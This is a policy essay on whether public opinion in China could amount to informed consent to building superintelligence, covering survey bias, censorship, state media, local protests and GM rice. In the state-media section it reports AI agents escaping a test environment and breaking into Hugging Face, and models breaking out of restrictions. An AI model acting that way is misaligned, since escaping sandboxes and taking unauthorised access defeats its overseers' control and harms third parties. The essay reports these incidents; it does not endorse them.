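Direct questions about the Party or its leaders probably overstate support in China by 5 to 30 points. Most studies still find majority support after correcting for this. Nobody can yet correct an ordinary survey person by person, because the studies disagree about who conceals the most. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* points to wealthy, urban, female and younger people, which would make online panels less reliable. Carter, Carter and Schick find no such pattern for wealth or urban residence,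 and their results suggest that ethnic minorities conceal more than the Han majority.

### Would people hide their views on AI?

Survey respondents in China would probably hide much less about AI than they do about the Party, because worrying about AI is currently officially acceptable. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a US research institute that wants international limits on AI, quotes Xi calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi in the state-run China Daily, even presents an argument for delay under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The students who ranked surveillance as their greatest concern about AI also gave a fairly awkward answer in a country that relies so heavily on surveillance.

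People in China are probably more positive about today's AI than Americans are, even if surveys greatly overstate Chinese approval. Suppose that 69% of Chinese respondents did say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. If they overstated their approval by 5 to 14 points, as in Nicholson and Huang's study of trust in government, the true figure would be 55 to 64%. With a bias of 25 points, it would be 44%, which is still above the 35% in the United States, though it would be hard to call strong support.

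Some survey questions about AI are more political than others. Gillespie and colleagues asked how confident people were that their government would develop and use AI in the public's interest, and China was among the countries where most people expressed at least moderate confidence. A Chinese respondent could reasonably read that as a question about the Party, so it makes sense to discount the answers in the same way.

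The same would happen to a question about superintelligence if the leadership took a firm position. If Beijing announced that China would build it, telling a pollster you disagreed would mean opposing a national project that Xi had endorsed. If Beijing backed a ban instead, people would have a reason to exaggerate their support for it. Either way, the survey would become less reliable just when it was needed to assess the public buy-in condition, which only matters once someone wants to build superintelligence.

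Asking earlier would avoid some of this pressure, but many people may not have thought about the question yet. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of AI catastrophe feel remote and Western to many in China, where the answer to a rogue AI could simply be to pull the plug. A person who has that picture in mind may sincerely approve of superintelligence without having considered a system that could stop anyone from unplugging it. (What people can learn about such risks under censorship is a separate problem.)

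### Liking AI is not agreeing to superintelligence

Even if every answer in these surveys was honest, the surveys would not show consent to superintelligence, most obviously because they are about a different subject. A patient who is glad that software checks her scans has expressed no view on whether anyone should build superintelligence. The risks also differ. A hospital can stop using bad software, but people may not be able to stop a superintelligence.

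A less obvious reason is that people may feel they have no choice but to embrace AI. Asterisk connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the 1990s, when more than 24 million state workers lost their jobs in market reforms that the government presented as inevitable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones.

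Someone who believes that AI is coming regardless has good reason to learn it, use it and tell a pollster that it is beneficial, even if they might have voted against it given the chance. Asterisk points out that questions about whether people trust or accept AI can't separate this kind of acceptance from actual support. In one survey, 95% of Chinese respondents accepted AI, but 49% expected it to replace jobs. This explanation is hard to test, and many people have benefited from new technology and expect to do so again. But it doesn't have to apply to everyone for a figure like 92% acceptance to be a poor measure of consent.

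The student survey shows that people can approve of AI and still have reservations about how it is developed. Since 80% expected more good than harm and 60.7% thought that safe development required cooperation with the United States, at least about 41% must have held both views. A government that quoted only the first result could claim that these students had bought in, even though many of them might well have opposed a Chinese superintelligence project that went ahead without the United States.

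A better survey is not hard to design. It could describe superintelligence in the Statement's own words, ask whether anyone should build it once scientists agree it is safe, and ask separately whether people want it and whether they think it is inevitable. A list experiment alongside the direct question would show how much fear affected the answers. China's leaders could still ignore the results or keep them secret.

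## Can people agree knowingly when the state controls the news?

Even a perfectly anonymous survey records only opinions people have formed from what they have heard. In China the state strongly influences what people hear, so someone could sincerely support building superintelligence without ever having heard a good argument against it. Such support would fail one of the four tests of consent, that people know what they are agreeing to.

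### How China controls information

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts groups China's censorship methods under fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people for what they write or share. The threat only works if people know about it, but knowing that a subject is forbidden can make them curious, so the authorities mostly threaten journalists, activists and users with large followings. Under a 2013 legal interpretation, for example, a user can go to prison for posting a defamatory rumour that others repost 500 times.

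Friction means making information slower or more expensive to reach. Censors delete posts, and they block foreign websites or slow them until they barely load. A determined reader can get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server abroad, but most people don't bother. They may not realise that a page is slow because of government policy.

Flooding means publishing so much other material that the unwanted item gets lost. In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts used leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi to estimate that government employees write about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary users. Most of the leaked posts praised the country or changed the subject, and very few argued with critics.

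The authorities can also intervene before newspapers and news sites publish a story. Propaganda officials tell editors which stories to leave out and which to run only in Xinhua's wording.

The state also controls chatbots, a newer channel. China Media Project describes standards from the Cyberspace Administration under which developers must test their models on at least 2,000 questions and update the list monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks in the standards. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu gave the answer that no such process existed. This doesn't show that Chinese chatbots play down the dangers of AI, but a reader who uses one to check a newspaper's account is relying on another source that the state has approved.

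### People can voice doubts but not organise

King, Pan and Roberts also measured what censors delete. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before censors could read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors deleted about 13% overall, mostly within a day.

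The researchers sorted the posts into 85 topics and looked for bursts of discussion. For each burst, they compared the deletion rate with the rate for the same topic at other times. When the burst was about an event that could bring people together to act, the deletion rate was 27 percentage points higher on average. When it was about government policy or other news, the rate was slightly lower than usual. Censors left up fierce attacks on leaders and their policies, but when a protest was under way they deleted posts that backed the government as well as posts that opposed it.

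One of their cases involved fear of a technology. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that the iodine in table salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. The rumour had nothing to do with the Chinese government, yet censors deleted a large share of the posts about it. Censors might well treat a panic about AI the same way, whatever officials thought of the worry behind it.

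The deleted posts in the 2011 data might have differed in some other way, so the three researchers ran an experiment for *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, some supporting the government and some criticising it, about events that did or did not involve collective action. Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to block posts about collective action. Criticising the government made no clear difference. The researchers also set up their own social media site in China, using the standard software, and asked the supplier's staff how to censor it.

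If this pattern holds for AI, Chinese censors would probably allow a post calling superintelligence reckless and the officials funding it fools, but delete one inviting people to gather outside a data centre.

The limit on organising also leaves people less informed. Most people hear about a technical risk because a union, a parents' group or a campaign has hired experts, published a report and kept the subject in the news for months. If such groups cannot form, doubts about AI stay scattered across individual posts, and nobody can tell how many others share them.

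These studies are more than a decade old, however, and may overstate how much criticism is safe today. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argue that much of the tolerated criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. Lao Dongyan, the Tsinghua law professor whose account the authorities suspended, had criticised state surveillance without calling for protests. Criticising the Chinese state's use of AI therefore seems riskier than expressing general worry about the technology.

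### Would people read the other side if they could?

Being able to reach uncensored news doesn't necessarily lead people to read it. In an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some of the students free software for reaching blocked websites (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites.

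Chen and Yang gave another group of students the same software and encouraged them with newsletters and payments for correct quiz answers, which they could find on the blocked Chinese-language site of the *New York Times*. The students began reading foreign news and kept reading it after the payments stopped. They came to know more about events that Chinese media had left out, trusted the central government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. Some paid for the software once the free access ended. Their roommates learned only a little from them.

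Most likely, the students had underestimated what they were missing. Free access did little while they saw no reason to use it, but after a few months of practice they found the foreign sites worth reading. A government that controls the news can therefore tolerate a few ways around its censorship, because people won't look for an argument they don't know exists.

These were students in the capital reading about politics, and people might be more curious about AI. Low demand for unfamiliar news is also not unique to China. Many Americans have never read a serious case for or against superintelligence either, though they are free to do so.

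### What Chinese readers heard about the danger

Censors have not kept the idea of AI catastrophe out of the Chinese press. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a dialogue between one of its commentators and the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Coverage grew in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

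Within days, *Qiushi*'s website explained the break-in in an article that a Western newspaper could have printed most of. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compares the agents to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The article introduces Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal. It also reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, given in Shanghai in 2025, of a 10 to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's reply that people are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

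American warnings also reached Chinese readers in September 2026. On September 10, Guangming Online republished a *Global Times* report that three researchers at Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report's opening. Also on September 10, the Chinese news site Guancha published *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), a long account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. The article said that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems, and that humans might be losing control of them.

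The commentary around these warnings usually presents the danger as an American failing. Zhong blames the break-in on a US policy that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and insists that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop AI. Meng (2026), in the *People's Daily* article *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering AI, the thousand-mile horse"), turns the aftermath into an argument for Chinese AI. Hugging Face's engineers could not use several closed models to analyse the attack because of the models' safety guardrails, so they used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2.

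Yu (2026) applies the same idea to public opinion in a *Beijing Youth Daily* article, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The ones to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'"). Yu fairly reports an engineer's charge that two leading companies are gambling with people's lives, and admits that some models have broken out of their restrictions in experiments. Yu then asks why Chinese society is so much more optimistic, and answers that wealthy companies control the government in the United States, so people there expect nobody to restrain the technology's owners. In China, Yu claims, everyone agrees that any force that harms society's basic welfare will be corrected.

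A reader who accepts that claim has no reason to ask for a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, because they expect the state to step in. Some readers may well have sound reasons to trust the state, and American companies do spend heavily on lobbying. But readers can't tell from the commentary whether the state has stepped in, or whether it would if the reckless company were Chinese.

### Slowing down as a Cold War plot

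Readers who know about the danger also need to know what could be done about it. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. An editorial in *Global Times*, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). But even this editorial treated loss of control as a real danger. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026), a Turkish news agency report, quotes the editorial's warning that shutting China out of AI innovation would make loss of control more likely.

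Global Times had some grounds for its reading of Amodei's essay. Its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted his hope that his measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead "significantly" over three to five years. It also reported his view that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

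Later articles were less fair. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said an investigation had found that the executives' real motive was market dominance, but its evidence was mostly the companies' continued expansion and interviews with Chinese analysts. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. By that reasoning, no American argument about pausing AI could count as a sincere argument about safety.

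These last three articles come from the paper's English edition, which is mainly for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what people in China read. There are also exceptions to that line, such as the interview in a state newspaper where Zeng Yi made his case for delay, although that was also in English.

### What the security minister and the Party journal warned about

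Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six dangers of AI on September 13, 2026, in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's state security minister: AI development brings six major risks and challenges") summarises them in his order. He puts political security first, saying that hostile forces can use fake videos and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply. The others are cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke points out that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction.

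The essay mentions the public mainly in two ways, neither of which involves asking people which risks they would accept. Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, presents people as the beneficiaries of innovation, which should satisfy their wish for a better life. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes some people as careless users who feed sensitive data to foreign AI products.

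Chen's remedies could even make the public less informed. They include punishing people who use AI to create and spread "harmful information", according to a machine translation quoted in Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Every government has reason to act against fake videos, but officials decide what counts as harmful, and they could apply the term to an AI-generated film about a Chinese superintelligence that escapes.

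The *Qiushi* article of November 16 went further than Chen by warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") also states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (Qing, 2026). According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The reference to human survival is clear on either reading.

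Only five months earlier, a related Party journal, Hongqi Wengao, had tried to calm readers. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), Yang Jianlei treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic errors, and describes AI as a tool without a will of its own. The two articles have different authors and do not prove that the Party changed its mind, but they show that officials and academics could read more than one view in approved journals.

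The remedies in the *Qiushi* article are much milder than its warning, and none of them involves the public. Qing proposes better monitoring technology, emergency-response systems, "red lines" and respect for each country's right to choose its own rules. Because governments distrust each other, the article recommends that they start with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it would postpone work on the threat to human survival.

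### Hidden from the public, or told from one side?

Anyone who followed the news closely in China in 2026 could learn that serious scientists fear AI could cause human extinction, that others disagree with them, and that AI agents had already escaped from a test. *Qiushi* is mainly for officials, but the *People's Daily*, Guancha and the *Beijing Youth Daily* reach well beyond them. This coverage is hard to reconcile with the view that China keeps its public out of the debate about superintelligence.

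The evidence fits better with a public that hears about the risk mostly as the state presents it. Such a public is like a patient whose doctor says that an operation can kill, but that the deaths happen at a badly run hospital across town and anyone who advises waiting works for that hospital. Even if all of this is true, the patient can't give informed consent without the record of the hospital where the operation will take place and an opinion from someone who doesn't work there.

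On superintelligence, Chinese citizens would be missing the record of their own country's laboratories. The incidents that these articles describe in detail all involve American companies, partly because those companies have the most advanced models and had disclosed serious failures. But a citizen deciding whether to support a Chinese project would need to know how Chinese models behave in the same tests, and who could stop the project if the models behaved badly.

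People who hear only one side can still become alarmed about superintelligence. If schools and television repeated *Qiushi*'s warning, people might want a halt everywhere, including in China. Supporters of a ban might welcome the state's influence in that case, but it would not make people better informed about the choice, and officials could reverse the message when policy changed. They have withdrawn alarming material before, including a documentary about air pollution in 2015.

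### Why lawful rivals make a difference

Readers in democracies don't get neutral information either. Elon Musk owns a company that builds AI and X, the social network where many Americans read about it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. When Amodei wrote his essay, he led a company that could profit from slower rivals.

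But an owner controls only what his own outlets publish. In the same week of September 2026, Americans could read Amodei's call for a slowdown and the House speaker's reply that a moratorium would give China the lead. Thorbecke called the slogan of Amodei's campaign "incredibly hollow". A journalist who catches a rival outlet hiding something gains from exposing it, and the government usually can't order both outlets to drop the story.

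Rival outlets also give insiders a way to reach the public. The *New York Times* article quoted by Cowhig reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of top AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. A similar letter from staff at Chinese laboratories would be an organised public demand, which is close to what King, Pan and Roberts found censors were most likely to delete. The people who know most about a Chinese superintelligence project would therefore find it hard to inform the public about it as a group.

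Legal rivals to state media make it possible to correct a false or one-sided account without the government's permission. This matters most when the government itself wants the public to agree. Rival outlets do not ensure that people are well informed, because readers can ignore them.

Beijing could inform its public fairly quickly if it wanted to. The students in Chen and Yang's study changed their reading habits within months, with only a newsletter and some paid quizzes to encourage them. A similar effort on superintelligence could send people the best arguments for and against building it, along with safety results from Chinese models. Someone outside the Party would have to choose the material, though, because propaganda officials would probably pick what people can already read.

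## Can local protests in China act as a public veto?

Chinese censors work hardest to suppress calls to gather, probably because protests sometimes succeed. Between 2007 and 2016, protesters in at least nine Chinese cities got officials to promise to cancel, suspend or move an industrial project, in some cases one worth billions of dollars. If residents could do the same to a superintelligence project, they would have a de facto veto over it.

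### What the protesters won

Five of the nine disputes were about plants making paraxylene (PX), a raw material for polyester. The costs in the table are approximate, and the crowd sizes are even rougher. Li, Koppenjan and Verweij (2016) warn in *Governing Environmental Conflicts in China* that Chinese media tend to report crowd sizes inaccurately.

| Place and date | Project and cost | Largest crowd | Promise | What followed |
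|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen, June 2007 | PX plant, $1.5 billion | 8,000 to 10,000 | Halt, then relocation | Built at Gulei, where it exploded in 2013 and 2015 |
| Dalian, August 2011 | Working PX plant, $1.5 billion | 12,000 | Closure and relocation | Production resumed |
| Shifang, July 2012 | Copper and molybdenum smelter, $1.6 billion | Thousands | Cancellation | Two top local officials lost their posts |
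| Qidong, July 2012 | Waste pipeline for a $2 billion paper mill | Thousands | Cancellation | The mill kept running |
| Ningbo, October 2012 | PX unit in a $9 billion refinery expansion | 1,000 | Cancellation | Another company opened a PX plant in the city in 2015 |
| Kunming, May 2013 | PX unit at a $3 billion refinery | Over 2,000 | Cancellation | Planning resumed, and the refinery opened in 2017 |
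| Jiangmen, July 2013 | Uranium-processing plant, $6 billion | 1,000 | Cancellation | The site stayed free of it |
| Maoming, March 2014 | PX plant, $0.6 billion | Up to tens of thousands | No plant if most residents objected | Shelved |
| Lianyungang, August 2016 | Nuclear reprocessing plant, $15 billion | Thousands | Suspension | Smaller plants went to the Gansu desert |

The Xiamen campaign began in March 2007, when Zhao Yufen, a chemist at Xiamen University, warned China's national political advisory body about the plant and some 105 of its members proposed moving it, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Thousands of residents marched on June 1, and the national environment agency advised the city to reconsider the project.

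The company eventually built the plant on the Gulei peninsula, about 90 kilometres from Xiamen according to Dialogue Earth's *Govt assurances on PX petchem plants vapourised after latest explosion*. Shine, a Shanghai news site, put the peninsula's population at 135,000. AsiaNews' *Popular protest makes government “move” polluting plant* reported when the move was approved that opposition there was less organised than in Xiamen. An explosion damaged nearby buildings in 2013. A second one in April 2015 injured twelve people, according to Chemistry World's *Twelve injured by explosion and fire caused by a leaking xylene tank*, and about 30,000 had to leave their homes. Moving the plant had shifted the danger from Xiamen's residents to people with less power to object.

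Dalian's PX plant was already running when a storm in August 2011 alarmed residents about it. Chemistry World's *As environmental awareness in China grows* describes how commentators hailed the promise to relocate the plant as the latest victory for environmental protest. But the plant stayed where it was and reopened after a brief closure. Li and colleagues record Ningbo's PX project as abandoned, so Dialogue Earth's claim that every PX project except Xiamen's eventually restarted seems too strong.

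Maoming's government came close to stating a public buy-in condition. Dialogue Earth's *Residents in Maoming protest against PX production* reports that the government said it would not pursue the plant "if a majority of residents object". But it held no vote, so nobody could establish whether a majority objected. Before the march, schools and petrochemical firms had asked people to sign pledges of support.

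The Lianyungang protests are the most encouraging case for anyone who hopes protest could stop a strategic technology. A state-owned nuclear company wanted to build a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant with a French partner, and the city suspended preliminary work within days of the first march. But Beijing had not yet chosen a site, so the protests ruled out one candidate and left the reprocessing programme intact.

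### Why officials give way

Each of these protests targeted a particular plant at a known address, and neighbours could gather outside a government office. Local officials had reason to worry because their superiors judge them partly on whether they keep order. In Shifang, both the Party secretary and the mayor lost their posts after the protest turned violent. Higher authorities could often let the protesters win without losing much, because the country can still build the plant somewhere else and people may blame the mayor instead of Beijing.

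Li and colleagues tested part of this explanation on ten heavily reported disputes over PX plants and waste incinerators between 2007 and 2013. They recorded whether more than 5,000 people took part, whether clashes caused injuries, how far the project had progressed and whether the central government supported the project after the protest. They then looked for combinations of these conditions that always occurred with the same outcome.

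Local governments cancelled or moved seven of the ten projects. The central government had publicly supported only the other three, in Dalian, Kunming and Pengzhou, and all three went ahead. In Pengzhou the authorities prevented the planned protest, and the PX plant reportedly went ahead in secret.

About 100 protesters were enough to get an incinerator moved from Tianjingwa, in Nanjing, while 12,000 could not get rid of the plant in Dalian. Because the result depends so little on how many people object, local protest does badly on honest counting, one of the four tests of consent.

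The cost of cancelling a project seems to matter more. Six of the seven projects officials abandoned were still in planning or early construction. The exception was an incinerator in Wuxi, which officials dismantled after trial operation had begun. About 10,000 people had protested there, and a later gathering led to a very violent confrontation with some 4,000 riot police.

Ten cases are too few to separate these causes. All three projects that survived had central support and had already received a lot of money, so either could explain why they went ahead. Li and colleagues also had to infer Beijing's position from what ministries and national media said after each protest. Beijing may have stayed silent in some cases because it expected the city to give in anyway.

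### Famous victories are unusual

Environmental protests seem to succeed more often than others. *How Large-Scale Protests Succeed in China* (Yang, 2016) examines 26 protests of more than 500 people, drawn from English-language news between 2011 and 2013. Nine of the ten environmental protests succeeded, compared with four of the ten others whose outcome was known. Yang attributes this to the central government's own promise of a cleaner environment, which gave protesters a legitimate cause and allies among officials and journalists, both of which protests about free speech or Tibetan independence lacked.

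Ninety per cent is almost certainly too high. Yang relied on news reports to decide whether a protest had succeeded, and points out that foreign reporters rarely return to see whether officials kept their promises. The nine successes include Dalian, and counting it as a failure lowers the figure to eight in ten.

A larger collection by the political scientist Cai Yongshun, which Yang summarises, shows very different results. It covers 266 cases of all kinds from 1994 to 2007, in which about 68% of the nonviolent protests and 74% of the violent ones failed. Some of the difference may reflect changing times, but how researchers find protests also matters. Göbel and Steinhardt, in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, found that social media captured 115 times as many protests in three Chinese megacities as English-language international news did. Small and peaceful protests were especially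 likely to be missing from other sources, so foreign readers mostly hear about the few that grow large enough to frighten a city government.

Success also depends on who is protesting. Shan (2014), in *China's Anti-Paraxylene Movements and Government's Responses*, notes that almost all the anti-PX campaigns took place in large cities and that most participants were middle class. Göbel, in *The Political Logic of Protest Repression in China*, analysed more than 70,000 protests and found that the authorities very seldom repressed small, peaceful labour protests in cities, while rural riots over pollution or land grabs almost always ended in arrests or official violence. So even if homeowners in Xiamen could veto a project by protesting, villagers in Gulei might not be able to.

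### Screening for anger in advance

Officials responded to protests partly by trying to predict them. In 2005, Suining, a city in Sichuan, began assessing whether new projects might cause unrest. In August 2012, weeks after the Shifang and Qidong protests, the National Development and Reform Commission required a "social stability risk assessment" for major investment projects that needed its approval.

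The developer must first ask affected people for their views and identify what might provoke them. A body chosen by the local government then rates the project's risk. The risk is high if most people object strongly enough to make mass unrest likely, medium if some object and conflict is possible, and low if most people support the project and only a few object. Under its rules, the commission can approve only low-risk projects with credible plans for preventing trouble.

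This assessment is an unreliable test of public buy-in. On paper, strong public opposition should stop a project before construction starts, and the assessment could give developers a reason to change their plans early, when changes are cheap. But the local government that chooses the assessor often wants the investment, and it can lower the risk of unrest by intimidating residents as well as by persuading them. The rating also measures how likely people are to make trouble, which is a poor guide to whether they agree. A superintelligence project that slightly worried millions of people, almost none of whom lived nearby, could easily receive a low rating.

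In Jiangmen, the assessment helped prompt a protest, which its designers probably didn't intend. The local government published a notice about the assessment in July 2013 and gave residents ten days to comment. Many of them learned from the notice of the plan to process uranium nearby, and they marched before the ten days were up. Without the notice, they might have found out only once construction was under way.

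Protest has improved some projects without stopping them. After a 2014 protest against an incinerator at Jiufeng, near Hangzhou, officials did more than calm the neighbours, and the experience informed national emission standards. In *“Project Battle” or “Policy War”?*, Phoebe Mengxiao Tang distinguishes lasting policy changes like this from decisions about a single site, and argues that researchers have largely overlooked the difference. For AI, a lasting safety rule would be worth far more than cancelling one building.

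### The price of taking part

A government can give protesters what they want and still punish their leaders. Li and colleagues, borrowing Cai's term, call this "compromising with discipline". After the Qidong protest, a court convicted more than a dozen participants even though the pipeline had been cancelled. In Shanghai in 2017, police detained people who marched against new housing rules, and the city softened the policy the next day (ChinaFile, *Do Street Protests Work in China?*, 2017). Residents can therefore change a decision by protesting, but they risk punishment for it.

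This risk helps to explain why the anti-PX campaigns had so few visible leaders. Shan describes the campaigns as mostly spontaneous, spread online and by text message. Dialogue Earth says that protesters deliberately avoided organising, which left nobody to negotiate on their behalf or keep the campaign going. Without leaders, protesters are harder to arrest but also less able to notice when a plant quietly reopens.

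Under Xi, who became Party leader in late 2012, the authorities have tried harder to persuade the public as well as control protests. Shan reports a large publicity campaign to improve the image of PX. The authorities have also left less room for independent groups. Civicus Monitor's *China*, an assessment from October 2026, rates the country's civic space as "closed" and says that protests still occur but that the authorities quickly repress them. Even keeping records of protests can be dangerous. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that the citizen journalist Xiao Wu has been missing since September 14, 2026. Informed sources link the detention to a report Xiao Wu compiled on labour disputes.

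People still protest in large numbers. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. But Freedom House logged 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, down 45% from a year earlier. It logged 948 in the third quarter, down 33%, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* ("Dissent breaks out across China, US NGO's figures show").

Those falls don't show that protest has become rarer. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) attributes much of the second-quarter drop to a censorship campaign that began on February 12, and estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. Censorship was already heavy. *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) found that two thirds of the 2,970 Douyin posts it checked about protests from the second half of 2025 had disappeared.

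Most protests in China today are about money or homes. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of the recorded events, often over unpaid wages, and homeowners led 27%. Protests against land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Local anger is still common, but little of it now seems to be aimed at a new technology.

### Could a crowd stop an AI project?

Data centres are the part of AI most like a chemical plant, because neighbours may object to their noise, power lines or water use. None of the grievances that Freedom House highlighted in the second quarter of 2026 concerned data centres, but that is weak evidence that Chinese residents accept them. A quarterly summary could easily miss a few noise complaints, and censors might have removed posts about a larger dispute. The government has also made such disputes less likely through its "Eastern Data,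 Western Computing" plan, which since 2022 has steered data centres towards inland regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where land is cheap and there are often fewer neighbours.

Even if residents did object to a data centre and won, the usual result is relocation. Relocation protected Xiamen because a fire in Gulei cannot reach it, but moving a data centre 90 kilometres, or even 2,000, would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that escapes human control.

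Protesters would also have to win nearly everywhere. If a developer could choose among ten sites, and residents near each had a 90% chance of blocking it, the chance of all ten being blocked would be 35%. At 70%, the share of projects that officials gave up in the Li study, it would be about 3%. These figures assume that each protest succeeds or fails independently. A national wave of alarm would improve the odds considerably, but that would be nationwide pressure rather than a local veto.

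People may not need to see the harm from superintelligence before they protest against it. A credible warning was enough to make Xiamen's residents march against a PX plant that did not yet exist, even though PX has relatively low toxicity, according to Chemistry World. But those residents knew where the danger would be and could picture a fire or a leak. A storm helped to set off the Dalian protest, and an earthquake drew attention to the plant in Pengzhou. People might react in the same way to an alarming AI accident, though with superintelligence the first serious accident could come too late for protest to help.

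People in China rarely protest over matters that bring them no personal benefit. *Value-driven contention in China* identified 67 such protests among more than 3,100 in three megacities between 2014 and 2016, or about 2%. In June 2026, residents of Chongqing protested for four days about a man who had killed cats and dogs. Arrests on the first day brought out more people, and police eventually ended the protest by force. A campaign against superintelligence could perhaps spread as quickly, but it would need a story as easy to grasp.

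The project's political status is a bigger obstacle. Anti-PX protesters could appeal to officials above the mayor, and many in Xiamen sent text messages to environmental officials in Beijing. If the national leadership sponsored a superintelligence project, protesters would have nobody higher to appeal to, and giving way would mean abandoning a national goal. Li and colleagues found central government support for the project in three cases, and the protests failed in all three. A strategic industry did lose a site in Lianyungang, so residents might be able to block an ordinary data centre even though AI is a priority.

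Secrecy would make protest harder still. Residents of Wuxi did not know about their incinerator until it began trial operation. AI training would be harder to notice than a plant with a chimney, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from the street as one streaming videos. By the time outsiders learned about the training, the developer would probably have spent most of the money, and officials have been least willing to give up projects at that stage. Engineers at the laboratory would know earlier, but they would take a much greater personal risk by speaking out than a homeowner does by joining a crowd.

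Protests about AI are more likely to start over lost jobs than over superintelligence, since workers already lead many protests in China. Large protests by laid-off workers might well worry the leadership, but it could calm the protesters by limiting where companies use AI while laboratories kept training more powerful models.

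## Has public opinion ever slowed a whole technology in China?

Consumers can reject a technology without gathering to protest, and in China this has sometimes worked. The best example is genetically modified (GM) rice. The Ministry of Agriculture certified two varieties as safe in 2009, yet ten years later farmers still could not legally grow them for sale, largely because so many people distrusted GM food. Officials moved Xiamen's chemical plant to a poorer district, but they kept GM rice out of commercial farming across the whole country.

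### The rice that passed its safety tests

Bt rice carries genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that protect the plant against some insect pests. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) reports that it needs 80% less pesticide than ordinary rice and that the official trials raised no food-safety concerns. But a GM crop in China needs both scientific and political approval, as *Biotechnology in China* (Xiao and Kerr, 2022) explains, and Bt rice received only scientific approval. Its certificates expired in 2014, and the ministry renewed them until the end of 2019 without allowing commercial planting.

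Waiting was expensive for the government, which had paid for much of the research. Pray (2018) told a US congressional commission, in *Agricultural Biotechnology Policy in China*, that the government's main GM breeding programme had a budget of $3.8 billion for 2008 to 2020. Jin and colleagues estimate that the delay cost China about $12 billion a year. In their model, adoption by farmers levels off at 55%. The model also seems to assume that shoppers would have bought the rice, so the real loss may have been smaller.

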